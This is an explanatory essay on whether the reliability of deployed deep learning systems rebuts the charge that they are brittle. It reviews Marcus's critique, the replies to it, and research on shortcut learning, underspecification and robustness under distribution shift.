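# Does the reliability of deep learning in recommendation, speech recognition and translation answer the charge that it is brittle?

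## The charge of brittleness and the reply from working systems

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers collect many labelled pictures and let the program adjust itself until its answers match the labels, rather than writing rules about ears and whiskers. The method became widely known in 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set a new standard for recognising objects in photographs. Huge numbers of people now use deep learning every day through recommender systems, which pick the films, songs or posts they see next; speech recognisers, which turn talk into text; and machine translation.

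Critics call deep learning brittle, meaning that it makes unpredictable errors in situations that differ from its training data (Melanie Mitchell, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). People said the same of the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules written by human specialists and often could not handle cases the specialists had left out.

Defenders of deep learning tend to answer the charge of brittleness by pointing to systems that work. If deep learning broke so easily, they argue, it could not transcribe and translate for so many people. The dispute sharpened in January 2018, when Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published a list of ten concerns about deep learning. Two well-known machine learning researchers, Thomas Dietterich and Yann LeCun, replied on Twitter within days.

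### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. The input is a row of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in the next row multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple curve to the total and passes the answer on. There are several such rows, called hidden layers, and the "deep" in deep learning refers only to how many there are. The final row is the output. A network for handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the largest output.

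The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. In training, the program takes a picture of a 7, compares the network's output with the right answer, and uses backpropagation to calculate which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error. It then changes each weight a little in that direction, a procedure called gradient descent, and repeats the process with the next picture. The 2012 image network had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories. The result of training is a mapping from pictures to labels, speech sounds to words, or French sentences to English ones.

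Nothing in this procedure refers to sevens or to French. The errors on the examples determine how the weights change, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. The range and frequency of inputs in those examples make up the training distribution. If a speech recogniser was trained mostly on newsreaders, their speech is at the centre of its training distribution, the speech of a toddler with a cold is at the edge, and a language missing from the examples is out of distribution, or unfamiliar.

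Marcus's critique rests on a distinction between interpolation, which fills in between known cases, and extrapolation, which goes outside them. If a child was 115 cm tall at six and 127 cm at eight, 121 cm is a good guess for seven, but extending the same straight line to age forty gives a height of over three metres. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) shows neural networks making this sort of mistake. The researchers trained networks of various designs to reproduce numbers between -5 and 5, then tested them on numbers from -20 to 20. The networks did well within the training range, but the average error rose steeply on both sides of it, and fastest for the designs with the most strongly curved units. Many of these networks could in principle have reproduced any number, but training did not lead them to that solution.

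The meaning of "between" is obvious for points on a line but less clear for photographs made of thousands of numbers. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used a strict geometric definition, on which a new input counts as interpolation only if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data. (If the data were pins on a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.) They argued that once the data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new input almost surely never falls inside the hull. On that definition, every successful image classifier extrapolates, so the criticism that it can only interpolate does not apply.

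In reply, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, measured test items by the activity in a network's last hidden layer instead of by raw pixels, and found that most do fall inside the hull. Closeness to the training examples also tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest, since Balestriero and his co-authors also doubted that the hull definition is very informative about performance. It seems best to treat familiarity as a matter of degree.

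### What Marcus charged

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) raises ten concerns about the method, including its need for large amounts of data and its opacity. Three of them bear most directly on products already in use.

The first is that what a network learns transfers poorly. A deep learning system had mastered the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a popular video credited it with realising that tunnelling through the wall was the best tactic. Researchers at the company Vicarious then made small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle higher or adding a wall in mid-screen, and a more advanced successor of the system failed. Marcus concluded that such systems had learned no concept of a wall or a paddle, only responses that suited one layout. He also cited a test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang of systems that answer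 questions about a short passage. When they added an irrelevant sentence to the passage, average accuracy across sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

Marcus also worried that deep learning presumes a stable world. That assumption holds for Go, whose rules never change, but not for politics or economies. His example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, did well at first, and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. It was not a deep network, so the example is only an analogy, but any method that learns from data can fail when the present stops resembling the past.

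The remaining concern is whether deep learning systems can be trusted. Marcus wrote that they handle a large part of their domain well but are easy to fool. Networks had mistaken patterns of yellow and black stripes for school buses, a parking sign covered in stickers for a full refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. These errors suggest that the networks were relying on something other than what a person looks at. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such errors, because researchers designed several of the examples to fool a network.

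Marcus saw all of these as versions of one problem, which is that networks do well near the core of their training data and start to break down towards its edges. He showed this with an example small enough that one can follow the whole mechanism by hand.

### Copying binary numbers

In 1997 Marcus trained simple networks to copy binary numbers. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks learned these examples and also copied even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on odd numbers, which end in 1. Given 1111 (fifteen), for example, they put out 1110 (fourteen).

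Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives a four-digit version. The training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and typical results look like this:

| Input | Correct copy | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The reason lies in the arithmetic of training. In the simplest network, with no hidden layer, the output for the last digit is

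y₄ = s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

where the x's are the four input digits, the w's are weights, b is a further adjustable number and s squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. After each example, gradient descent changes the weight on the last digit by

Δw₄ = −η · δ · x₄

where η is the size of the step and δ measures how far, and in which direction, the output was off. For every even number x₄ is 0, so the change is 0 as well. The one weight that would have to carry the last digit across never moves from its random starting value. Meanwhile the right answer for that output is 0 every single time, and training adjusts everything else to produce 0. Then 1111 arrives, and all that the network has learned pushes the last digit to 0. Marcus reports that adding hidden units or hidden layers made no difference.

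Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the experiment with five digits, training on the sixteen even numbers up to thirty and testing on the sixteen odd ones. Across a hundred runs, the ordinary network scored 100% on the evens and 12% on the odds. The 12% is presumably luck, since a weight that training leaves at its random starting value will sometimes happen to be suitable. A convolutional network scored 100% on both. It applies one small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns about copying a 1 in the third place automatically applies in the fifth. Image recognisers use the same method to detect a dog anywhere in a photograph. Marcus had already accepted in 2018 that convolution solves this kind of problem, but he denied that it was a general solution.

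*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports that many readers ridiculed this toy example. The paper presents four fixes, each of which cut the error on odd numbers from 0.99 to less than 0.0001. One was convolution. Another swapped the codes for 0 and 1 so that the last digit was always "on" during training, which the paper acknowledges was a crude hack. In all four, a person who already knew that the task was copying built some of that knowledge in.

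A fair objection to Marcus is that the even numbers do not determine what to do with the last digit, since "copy every digit" and "copy the first three and write 0" both fit them perfectly. People choose the first rule because they assume all the digits work alike, but an ordinary network has no such assumption built in. A theorem in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that if some transformation leaves both the training set and the learning algorithm unchanged, the resulting predictor must treat an input and its transformed version alike. If a network must learn that doubled letters are good (aa, bb) and mixed pairs are bad (ab), from examples that never contain y or z, then swapping y and z in the second position does not change the training set. When the letters have codes with no features in common, the network therefore has to rate yy and yz equally, although only yy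 is doubled. Some generalisation becomes possible when the codes do share features.

So the network's answer is not irrational, but the problem remains because real data also vary in ways that the training data did not. Mitchell and his co-authors gave an example from language. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A network trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs recognised 85.9% of the contradictions in the test set, but only 78.1% of the same pairs in reverse order. With the symmetry built into its design, the network scored 85.7% and 85.2%. The first network's eight-point drop is much smaller than the total failure on the last binary digit, and is probably closer to the brittleness of a working product.

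In 2020 Marcus called an intelligence "pointillistic" if it works in many cases but fails in others that look much the same, in a way that is hard to predict. One of his examples is a vision system that recognises school buses in general but not a school bus lying on its side on a snowy road. He distinguished this from narrowness, as in a game program that cannot handle a board of a different size. A user knows where the game program's limit is, but pointillistic failures are scattered among the cases a system is supposed to handle, so a user who has seen it recognise a hundred buses has little warning that it will miss the next one.

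### The replies of January 2018

Dietterich, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, called the article disappointing in a tweet of 4 January, reprinted by The Next Web (2018). He complained that Marcus had barely addressed some of deep learning's achievements, including translation, and had played down others. In the same thread, quoted in Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), he wrote that deep learning learns representations as well as mappings. A neural translation system, he said, reads the source sentence, holds a representation of it in memory and generates the target sentence from that, and it "works better than anything GOFAI ever produced". GOFAI is "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition of explicit symbols and rules, parts of which Marcus wanted the field to revive. Dietterich added that deep learning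 was a new style of programming, whose reusable parts researchers were still working out.

LeCun, a pioneer of the field who was then directing AI research at Facebook, said "Tom is exactly right." He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs a labelled answer for every example. He also said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

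LeCun's charge of confusion is hard to reconcile with Marcus's paper. In a section on learning without labels, Marcus said outright that it was not opposed to deep learning, and he explained why he thought unlabelled data would not solve the problems on his list. Dietterich's complaint is stronger. Marcus names translation as a success at the beginning and end of his paper but doesn't discuss it in between, though it is an awkward case for his account. He says deep learning works best with a large body of data and a limited set of categories to sort it into. Speech recognition fits that description because a language has a limited stock of sounds, but translation has to handle an unlimited range of sentences. Marcus himself had described deep learning applied to open-ended language understanding as a square peg in a round hole.

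Dietterich also challenged the central distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. Mitchell and his co-authors report his view that no method extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation from X to Y is interpolation within a representation that makes X and Y look the same. Convolution fits this description rather well, since its shared weights make a 1 in the last place look the same as a 1 anywhere else. Mitchell's group offered Edmond Halley as a counterexample. In 1705 Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbit took twice as long as any that Newton had known. Dietterich could answer that Newton's law is the representation in which comets and planets look alike. The disagreement then shifts from whether extrapolation exists to whether training on data will supply good representations or somebody has to build them in.

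Before anyone replied, Marcus had already conceded in his 2018 paper that deep learning works well in stable domains such as speech recognition, that nobody should abandon it, and that symbolic systems on their own had often proved brittle too. When the dispute resumed late that year, he repeated the point in the Nautilus essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), calling deep learning a "terrific tool" for perceptual classification, such as recognising syllables and objects. He wrote that he hated the notion that it had no demonstrable limits and might reach general intelligence by itself.

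### Three claims in one word

A good part of the crossfire comes from the word "brittle", which can stand for any of three claims:

- (a) Deep learning models fail on unfamiliar inputs.
- (b) They are therefore unfit even for narrow products, such as transcribing speech or ranking films.
- (c) Deep learning alone cannot yield general intelligence.

Marcus asserted (a), and the copying experiment is an argument for it. Dietterich did not deny it. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published a few months before the exchange, he praised the recent gains in speech and translation but argued that AI was not yet robust enough for uses that put lives at risk. He noted that computer vision systems sometimes make errors no human would make, and he was most interested in the "unknown unknowns", the parts of the world that a system's model leaves out. Seven years later, in *AI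 in Open Worlds* (2024), he reviewed progress on coping with novel categories and unforeseen kinds of failure. He and Marcus disagreed about the cause of such failures and the remedy.

A working product most obviously contradicts claim (b), but neither side was defending that claim. Marcus came closest when he wrote that it is fairly easy to make a learned system work in limited circumstances and quite hard to guarantee that it will work in others, but this is a warning to engineers rather than a verdict on speech recognition. In a later essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he wrote that deep learning is at its best where stakes are low and perfect results are optional. His example was his phone, which found an old photograph of a rabbit at once but sometimes mixed up his two children, an error he could tolerate. He did not extend that tolerance to radiology or driving.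 In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations*, he allows that 80% accuracy may be all right for recommendation engines. Dietterich had drawn almost the same distinction in 2017, listing recommendation engines and voice assistants among the low-stakes uses in which errors are easy to manage.

The main dispute was over (c). Marcus's paper opens by arguing that the field needs other techniques alongside deep learning to reach artificial general intelligence. Dietterich's remark about a new style of programming and LeCun's about supervised learning were both replies to that argument. If deep learning is a growing toolkit, one cannot infer its limits from the systems of 2017. Marcus later conceded to Dietterich that nobody had formally proved any such limits, but he thought the evidence for them was strong. He also came to distinguish closed-ended tasks,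 such as transcribing speech, from open-ended ones, so that success at the former would be only weak evidence about the latter.

Dietterich's point about translation compares two methods at a single task, so it counts directly against (b). It also has some bearing on (c), because part of Marcus's remedy was to bring back symbols, and symbolic methods had just done worse at translation. It does not affect (a), since a translation system can beat every rival on average and still fail on sentences unlike those it learned from.

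## What accuracy on familiar inputs says about accuracy on unfamiliar ones

How far failures on unfamiliar inputs pull down a product's average depends on how often it meets such inputs. Let p be the share of unfamiliar inputs among everything a product meets in use. Its overall error rate is then

E = (1 − p)·E_familiar + p·E_unfamiliar

Suppose a system gets 3% of familiar inputs wrong and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of its inputs are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 30% = 3.54%. This is only slightly above the 3% error rate on familiar inputs, even though the system is ten times worse on unfamiliar ones. If the company then launches the product in a new country and the share of unfamiliar inputs rises to 20%, the same model's overall error rate rises to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.4%.

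The average error rate alone doesn't determine the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The system just described has an average of 3.54%, but so does a system that errs at that rate on both kinds of input, which no critic would call brittle. A system that fails on every unfamiliar input would also average 3.54% if it got only 1.57% of the familiar ones wrong.

The average does set a ceiling, since E_unfamiliar cannot be more than E/p. If E is 3.54% and p is 2%, the ceiling is 177%, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. If p is 20%, the system gets at most 17.7% of unfamiliar inputs wrong, which is real evidence of robustness. So the defenders' argument from working products depends on how often those products receive unfamiliar inputs. Having more satisfied users makes the estimate of E more precise, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes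 from unfamiliar inputs.

Splitting inputs into two groups is crude, since familiarity is a matter of degree, but a finer split would only add more unknowns.

### Shortcuts

Developers usually test a model on examples they picked at random from the training data and held back. This gives a good estimate of E_familiar but no direct information about E_unfamiliar. A small experiment shows how much the two can differ.

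*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use their position rather than their shape.

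At least three rules would have solved the original task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a network on held-back pictures from the same source cannot show which rule it learned. Geirhos and his co-authors call a rule a shortcut if it does well on such tests but fails when conditions change. They note that a convolutional network, the kind that also solved Marcus's copying task, could not have learned the position rule.

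Image-recognition networks also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets will remove the problem, since cows mostly stand on grass in those as well.

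Animals use shortcuts too. Rats in one laboratory seemed to distinguish colours they should barely have been able to see, until the researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint.

High accuracy on familiar inputs can raise an average substantially. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested text classifiers whose training data contained a misleading link between an actor and the correct label. With standard training, accuracy was 87.0% when this cue agreed with the label, 75.9% on clean text and 57.4% when the cue contradicted the label. A method designed to discourage such shortcuts scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1% in the same conditions. If the three conditions count equally, standard training averages 73% and the other method 70%, so a buyer who saw only the averages would choose the more brittle classifier.

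### Equal scores, different models

Shortcuts explain how a model can pass its tests and fail elsewhere. A further problem is that two models with the same test score may fail on different things.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.45 with D = 4 days equally well. Each infected person initially infects three others in the first case but only 1.8 in the second, so the two epidemics eventually look very different.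 In their simulation, parameters that fitted the early data identically gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

The untrained weight in Marcus's copying task is a small case of the same thing.

D'Amour's team trained a standard image recogniser, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the fifty copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so one copy might easily score 17% and another 22%. The copies' scores on the ordinary images did not usefully predict which would do better on the pixelated ones.

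The copies also disagreed about individual pictures. Two of them typically gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, they disagreed on 51%. Their overall accuracies on ObjectNet were nevertheless very close, at about 26%. (Some of that disagreement is between two wrong answers, since the copies got most of these pictures wrong.)

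The researchers found a similar pattern in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the final stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave about equally accurate confidence estimates on all the familiar cameras, but the accuracy of those estimates differed markedly on the new one. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 287 images came from that camera, but a clinic could not have told from the standard test how the copy it bought would perform with new equipment.

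Some shortcuts are also cases of underspecification. In the star-and-moon task, shape and position worked equally well, so nothing in the data favoured the rule that people wanted. Other shortcuts improve the test score. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, so a network that uses the ink will do better on such images than one that ignores it. Engineers can then expect every well-trained copy to have the same fault, and if they find it in one, they will know to look for it in the others. When the data favour neither rule, copies may learn different ones, so each has to be tested separately.

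### Accuracy on the line

Defenders of deep learning have a good empirical reply to this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether models that do better on familiar inputs also do better on unfamiliar ones. They trained many kinds of model, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern networks, on the same data. They then measured each model's accuracy on held-back familiar data and on data that differed in some way, and plotted one against the other. The study covered more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations.

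For many kinds of change, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, R² measures how well accuracy on familiar inputs predicts accuracy on the changed test, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Changed test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | New pictures collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
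| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise, equally strong in all directions | 0.44 |
| Breast tissue slides | Slides from a new hospital | No precise line |

Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, raised its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures together, keeping it on the same line. This counts against the view that progress on benchmarks is only better memorisation, since scores on new pictures should then have stalled while scores on the old ones rose.

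The line usually lies below the point of equal accuracy, however, so there is a persistent gap. It is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Miller's team offered a simple theory of why a line appears. Imagine two categories as two clouds of points, and suppose that the change in conditions pulls the clouds closer together by a factor α, spreads each of them out by a factor γ and pushes them in a random direction. Then, approximately,

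Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the change) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. The random push hardly matters, because in a space with very many dimensions it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction a given model relies on.

In one of their simulations, α/γ was 0.7. With that value, a model with 10% error on familiar inputs has 18.5% error on unfamiliar ones, one with 5% has 12.5%, and one with 1% has 5.2%. Unfamiliar error falls more slowly than familiar error, so when familiar error falls to a tenth of its original value, unfamiliar error falls only to somewhat more than a quarter of its own.

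According to the theory, the relation between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones can also disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the change in the inputs. A shortcut can have much the same effect without an adversary. If a network identifies cows by the grass, a change of background is not a random direction, because it affects exactly the feature that the network uses.

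Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already used such a line as a baseline. Suppose that one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a changed one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the changed test, but it has lost 14 points where the other lost 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori's team defined effective robustness as

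ρ = accuracy on the changed test − the accuracy that the line predicts

A model on the line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is. The researchers evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness raised ρ little or not at all under natural changes, such as new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave small gains, though not in every case.

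All the standard models that Taori and colleagues plotted did worse on a later replication of the ImageNet test than on the original. They point out that people classify the two sets of pictures about equally well. Harder pictures therefore do not seem to explain the gap.

The results from Miller's team and D'Amour's team are compatible because the teams looked at different things. Miller's line runs through models of widely varying accuracy, while D'Amour's team measured the scatter among models with the same accuracy on familiar inputs. That scatter was 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which would be too small to see on Miller's plots, and 2.4 points on pixelated images. Someone choosing between a 70% model and a 90% model can therefore be fairly confident that the 90% model will also do better on new photographs, but the line is little help in choosing between two models that both score 76%.

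The line supports much of the defenders' case against the charge of brittleness. High accuracy in service is some evidence that a model will also be more accurate than weaker models on unfamiliar inputs. But one can read E_unfamiliar off the line only if somebody has already measured the line for that particular change in inputs.

### Where the relation breaks

The tissue slides are the most worrying exception in Miller's study. Models had to judge whether a patch of tissue contained a tumour, and the slides from the new hospital differed mainly in how staff had stained and scanned them. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on those from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

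Random noise was a milder exception, which the researchers could partly explain. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This fits their theory, but natural changes need not match the pattern of the training data.

Work since 2024 has found cases in which the relation reverses and models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs do worse on unfamiliar ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced a reversal with satellite images. They arranged the training data so that the region of the world was a clue to the object in the picture, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among networks trained until they fitted every label, including the corrupted ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar inputs had lower accuracy on the unaltered test. The relation was positive with clean labels,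 and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had fitted all the corrupted labels. They trained more than 400 models in total.

The proposed explanation is that nothing relevant in a mislabelled picture supports its label, so a network can fit it only by using irrelevant details. Each memorised wrong label makes the network depend on more of these details, and its accuracy suffers when they change. In a simplified simulation, adding more data with the same share of wrong labels raised accuracy on familiar inputs and lowered it on inputs where those details had changed. Corrupting half the labels is extreme, however, and in the paper's own results the shortcut alone was not enough to reverse the relation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy. The work shows that the relation can reverse, but doesn't establish that it does so in ordinary products.

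More generally, the line may partly reflect the choice of tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a changed test reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the line disappears under those conditions. They found that most of the leading benchmarks still show the line, and concluded that these benchmarks change many things about the pictures but leave the shortcuts working. For example, a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them will still do well on new photographs of cows if those also contain grass.

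Even when a test set contains misleading cases, its average can hide them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for groups of examples on which the usual positive correlation between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones fails. For chest X-rays, they took 1,800 models trained to detect any abnormality in a scan and tested them on a collection of scans that was not in the training data. The correlation was 0.86 over the whole collection but −0.60 within a subset of 55,000 scans, about three quarters of the total. In photographs from a wildlife camera at a new location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a group of about a sixth of the pictures. That group included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training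 data, with the animal in the centre and in daylight.

Searching through enough subsets can turn up a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers chose the subsets with one group of models and checked the correlation on others. Random subsets showed the usual positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the search was not just picking out hard cases. The subsets also varied a lot in size. In PACS, a test that goes from photographs and paintings to sketches, the negative correlation was confined to less than a tenth of the examples.

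A negative correlation means that the models that did better on familiar scans tended to do worse than the others on three quarters of the X-rays, not that the models did badly on those X-rays. A hospital makes the same comparison between models when it picks the one with the best benchmark score. The overall correlation would reassure the hospital, but wrongly for many of its patients.

Most of this evidence comes from images. For language, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that models that score better on familiar text also tend to score better on other text, and treats this as a trivial effect to be subtracted before studying anything else. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a less consistent relation, which can be a straight line, a line with a bend or a V, depending on the task, the size of the model and the length of training. Along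 one arm of the V, performance on unfamiliar text gets worse as performance on familiar text improves.

### Lohn's test of brittleness

The line compares models with one another, so it gives little information about how a single model behaves as conditions steadily worsen, which is what people usually mean by brittleness. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University tested that behavior directly.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, defined a brittle system as one that works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. He doubted that deep networks fit either part of this definition. He argued that they were not reliable enough within their bounds, because even the best image classifiers erred far more often than safety-critical industries allow, and that they got worse only gradually outside those bounds.

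For the second point he took a thousand random ImageNet pictures and damaged them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening, brightening and black squares over part of the image. Each kind of damage had ten strengths. The weakest was just noticeable to a person, and the strongest was usually severe but left the picture recognisable. He ran five well-known networks on all the damaged pictures without retraining them.

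Accuracy mostly declined gradually. Under one kind of blur, it fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small squares scattered over the picture hurt every network more than one large square that hid about the same area. The networks also had different weaknesses. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were fairly steady under changes in brightness, while Inception did poorly with those changes but comparatively well with noise. An engineer who had measured one network's decline under one kind of damage therefore could not assume the same curve for another network or another kind of damage.

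Lohn concluded that the decline was "not so starkly different from humans". He acknowledged that he had not tested any humans, explaining that these networks had not been designed for unfamiliar inputs. He cited an earlier experiment by Geirhos and others in which people outperformed networks on most kinds of damage. He also used a narrower range of strengths for two kinds of noise because they impair networks more than people, so the curves for those two look gentler relative to human performance than they would have on the original scale. His other evidence, published results for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, did include human scores.

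Another limit is that all ten kinds of damage were artificial. Taori's team found that a model's robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with its robustness to new photographs. A network might therefore lose accuracy only gradually as images are blurred and still do badly on pictures taken in an unfamiliar place.

Lohn's result does not refute Marcus's charge of unpredictable failures, such as the missed school bus in the snow, because Lohn's curves are averages over a thousand pictures, and a smooth average is compatible with abrupt individual failures. Suppose a network recognises each picture perfectly up to some level of blur and then fails on it completely. If 80 of the thousand pictures reach their limit at each step, average accuracy falls by a steady 8 points per step, even though the network fails abruptly on each picture. Distinguishing gradual from abrupt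 failure would require following individual pictures, and Lohn reported only averages.

His result counts against a stronger claim that critics sometimes make, that performance collapses as soon as inputs leave the training distribution. An engineer who knows that accuracy drops by a few points with moderate blur can also use that information to decide how much blur to allow, but a user with one photograph cannot do much with it. The disagreements between D'Amour's fifty copies are closer to Marcus's point, because they show that which pictures a network gets wrong can depend on chance in training.

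But recent work suggests that individual failures can be partly predicted. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) found that networks that had learned a shortcut handle the examples that follow it by one shared rule, but learn the exceptions more or less one at a time. The exceptions are therefore more fragile, and a fixed small disturbance to the input changes the network's answer on them far more often. On Waterbirds, a test in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, a network trained in the standard way got only 57.3% right in the worst-affected group. Kumar used the disturbance to find the fragile training examples and retrained with more weight on them, which raised the figure to 80.8%. With labels that identified the groups in advance, it would have been 85.8%.

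This supports Marcus's description of a system that works by rule in most cases and patchily in the rest. It counts somewhat against the idea that nobody can know where the system will fail, at least for examples the developers already have. An error like the one on the bus in the snow is harder to find in advance if their collection has no similar picture.

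## How working products are kept on familiar ground

A company can sell a reliable product even if the model inside it is brittle. Overall error depends on how badly the model handles unfamiliar inputs and on p, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, so engineers can reduce error by lowering p without improving the model. They can also catch wrong answers before anyone acts on them.

### Broader training data

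The most direct way to lower p is to add the unfamiliar inputs to the training data. If Marcus's copying network had also trained on some odd numbers, the weight on the last digit would have moved, and the network could have learned to copy that digit. Image researchers have long done something similar. The 2012 image network trained on each picture in many positions, in mirror image and at different brightnesses.

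CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, took this much further by learning from 400 million pictures on the web and the text that went with them. In training, the program turns each picture and caption into a row of numbers, then adjusts the weights so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, it picks the closest of several phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the replication of the ImageNet test, but CLIP loses only about 6. It has high effective robustness, in the terms that Taori's team introduced.

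CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained some models on the captions and others on the usual category labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP, so learning from language was not the cause. They also trained a model on 15 million Flickr pictures, using the captions only to find category names, which gave them labels for about a ninth of the pictures. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model that used all the captions, and was about as robust. The amount of data was not the cause either, since more data of the same kind only moves a model along the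 same line. The best remaining explanation was that the web pictures were more varied.

Varied web pictures might help a model by teaching it what dogs look like in general, so that it recognises them in new styles, or by already including the styles used in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) seemed to support the first explanation, because removing the training pictures most similar to the test pictures did little harm to performance.

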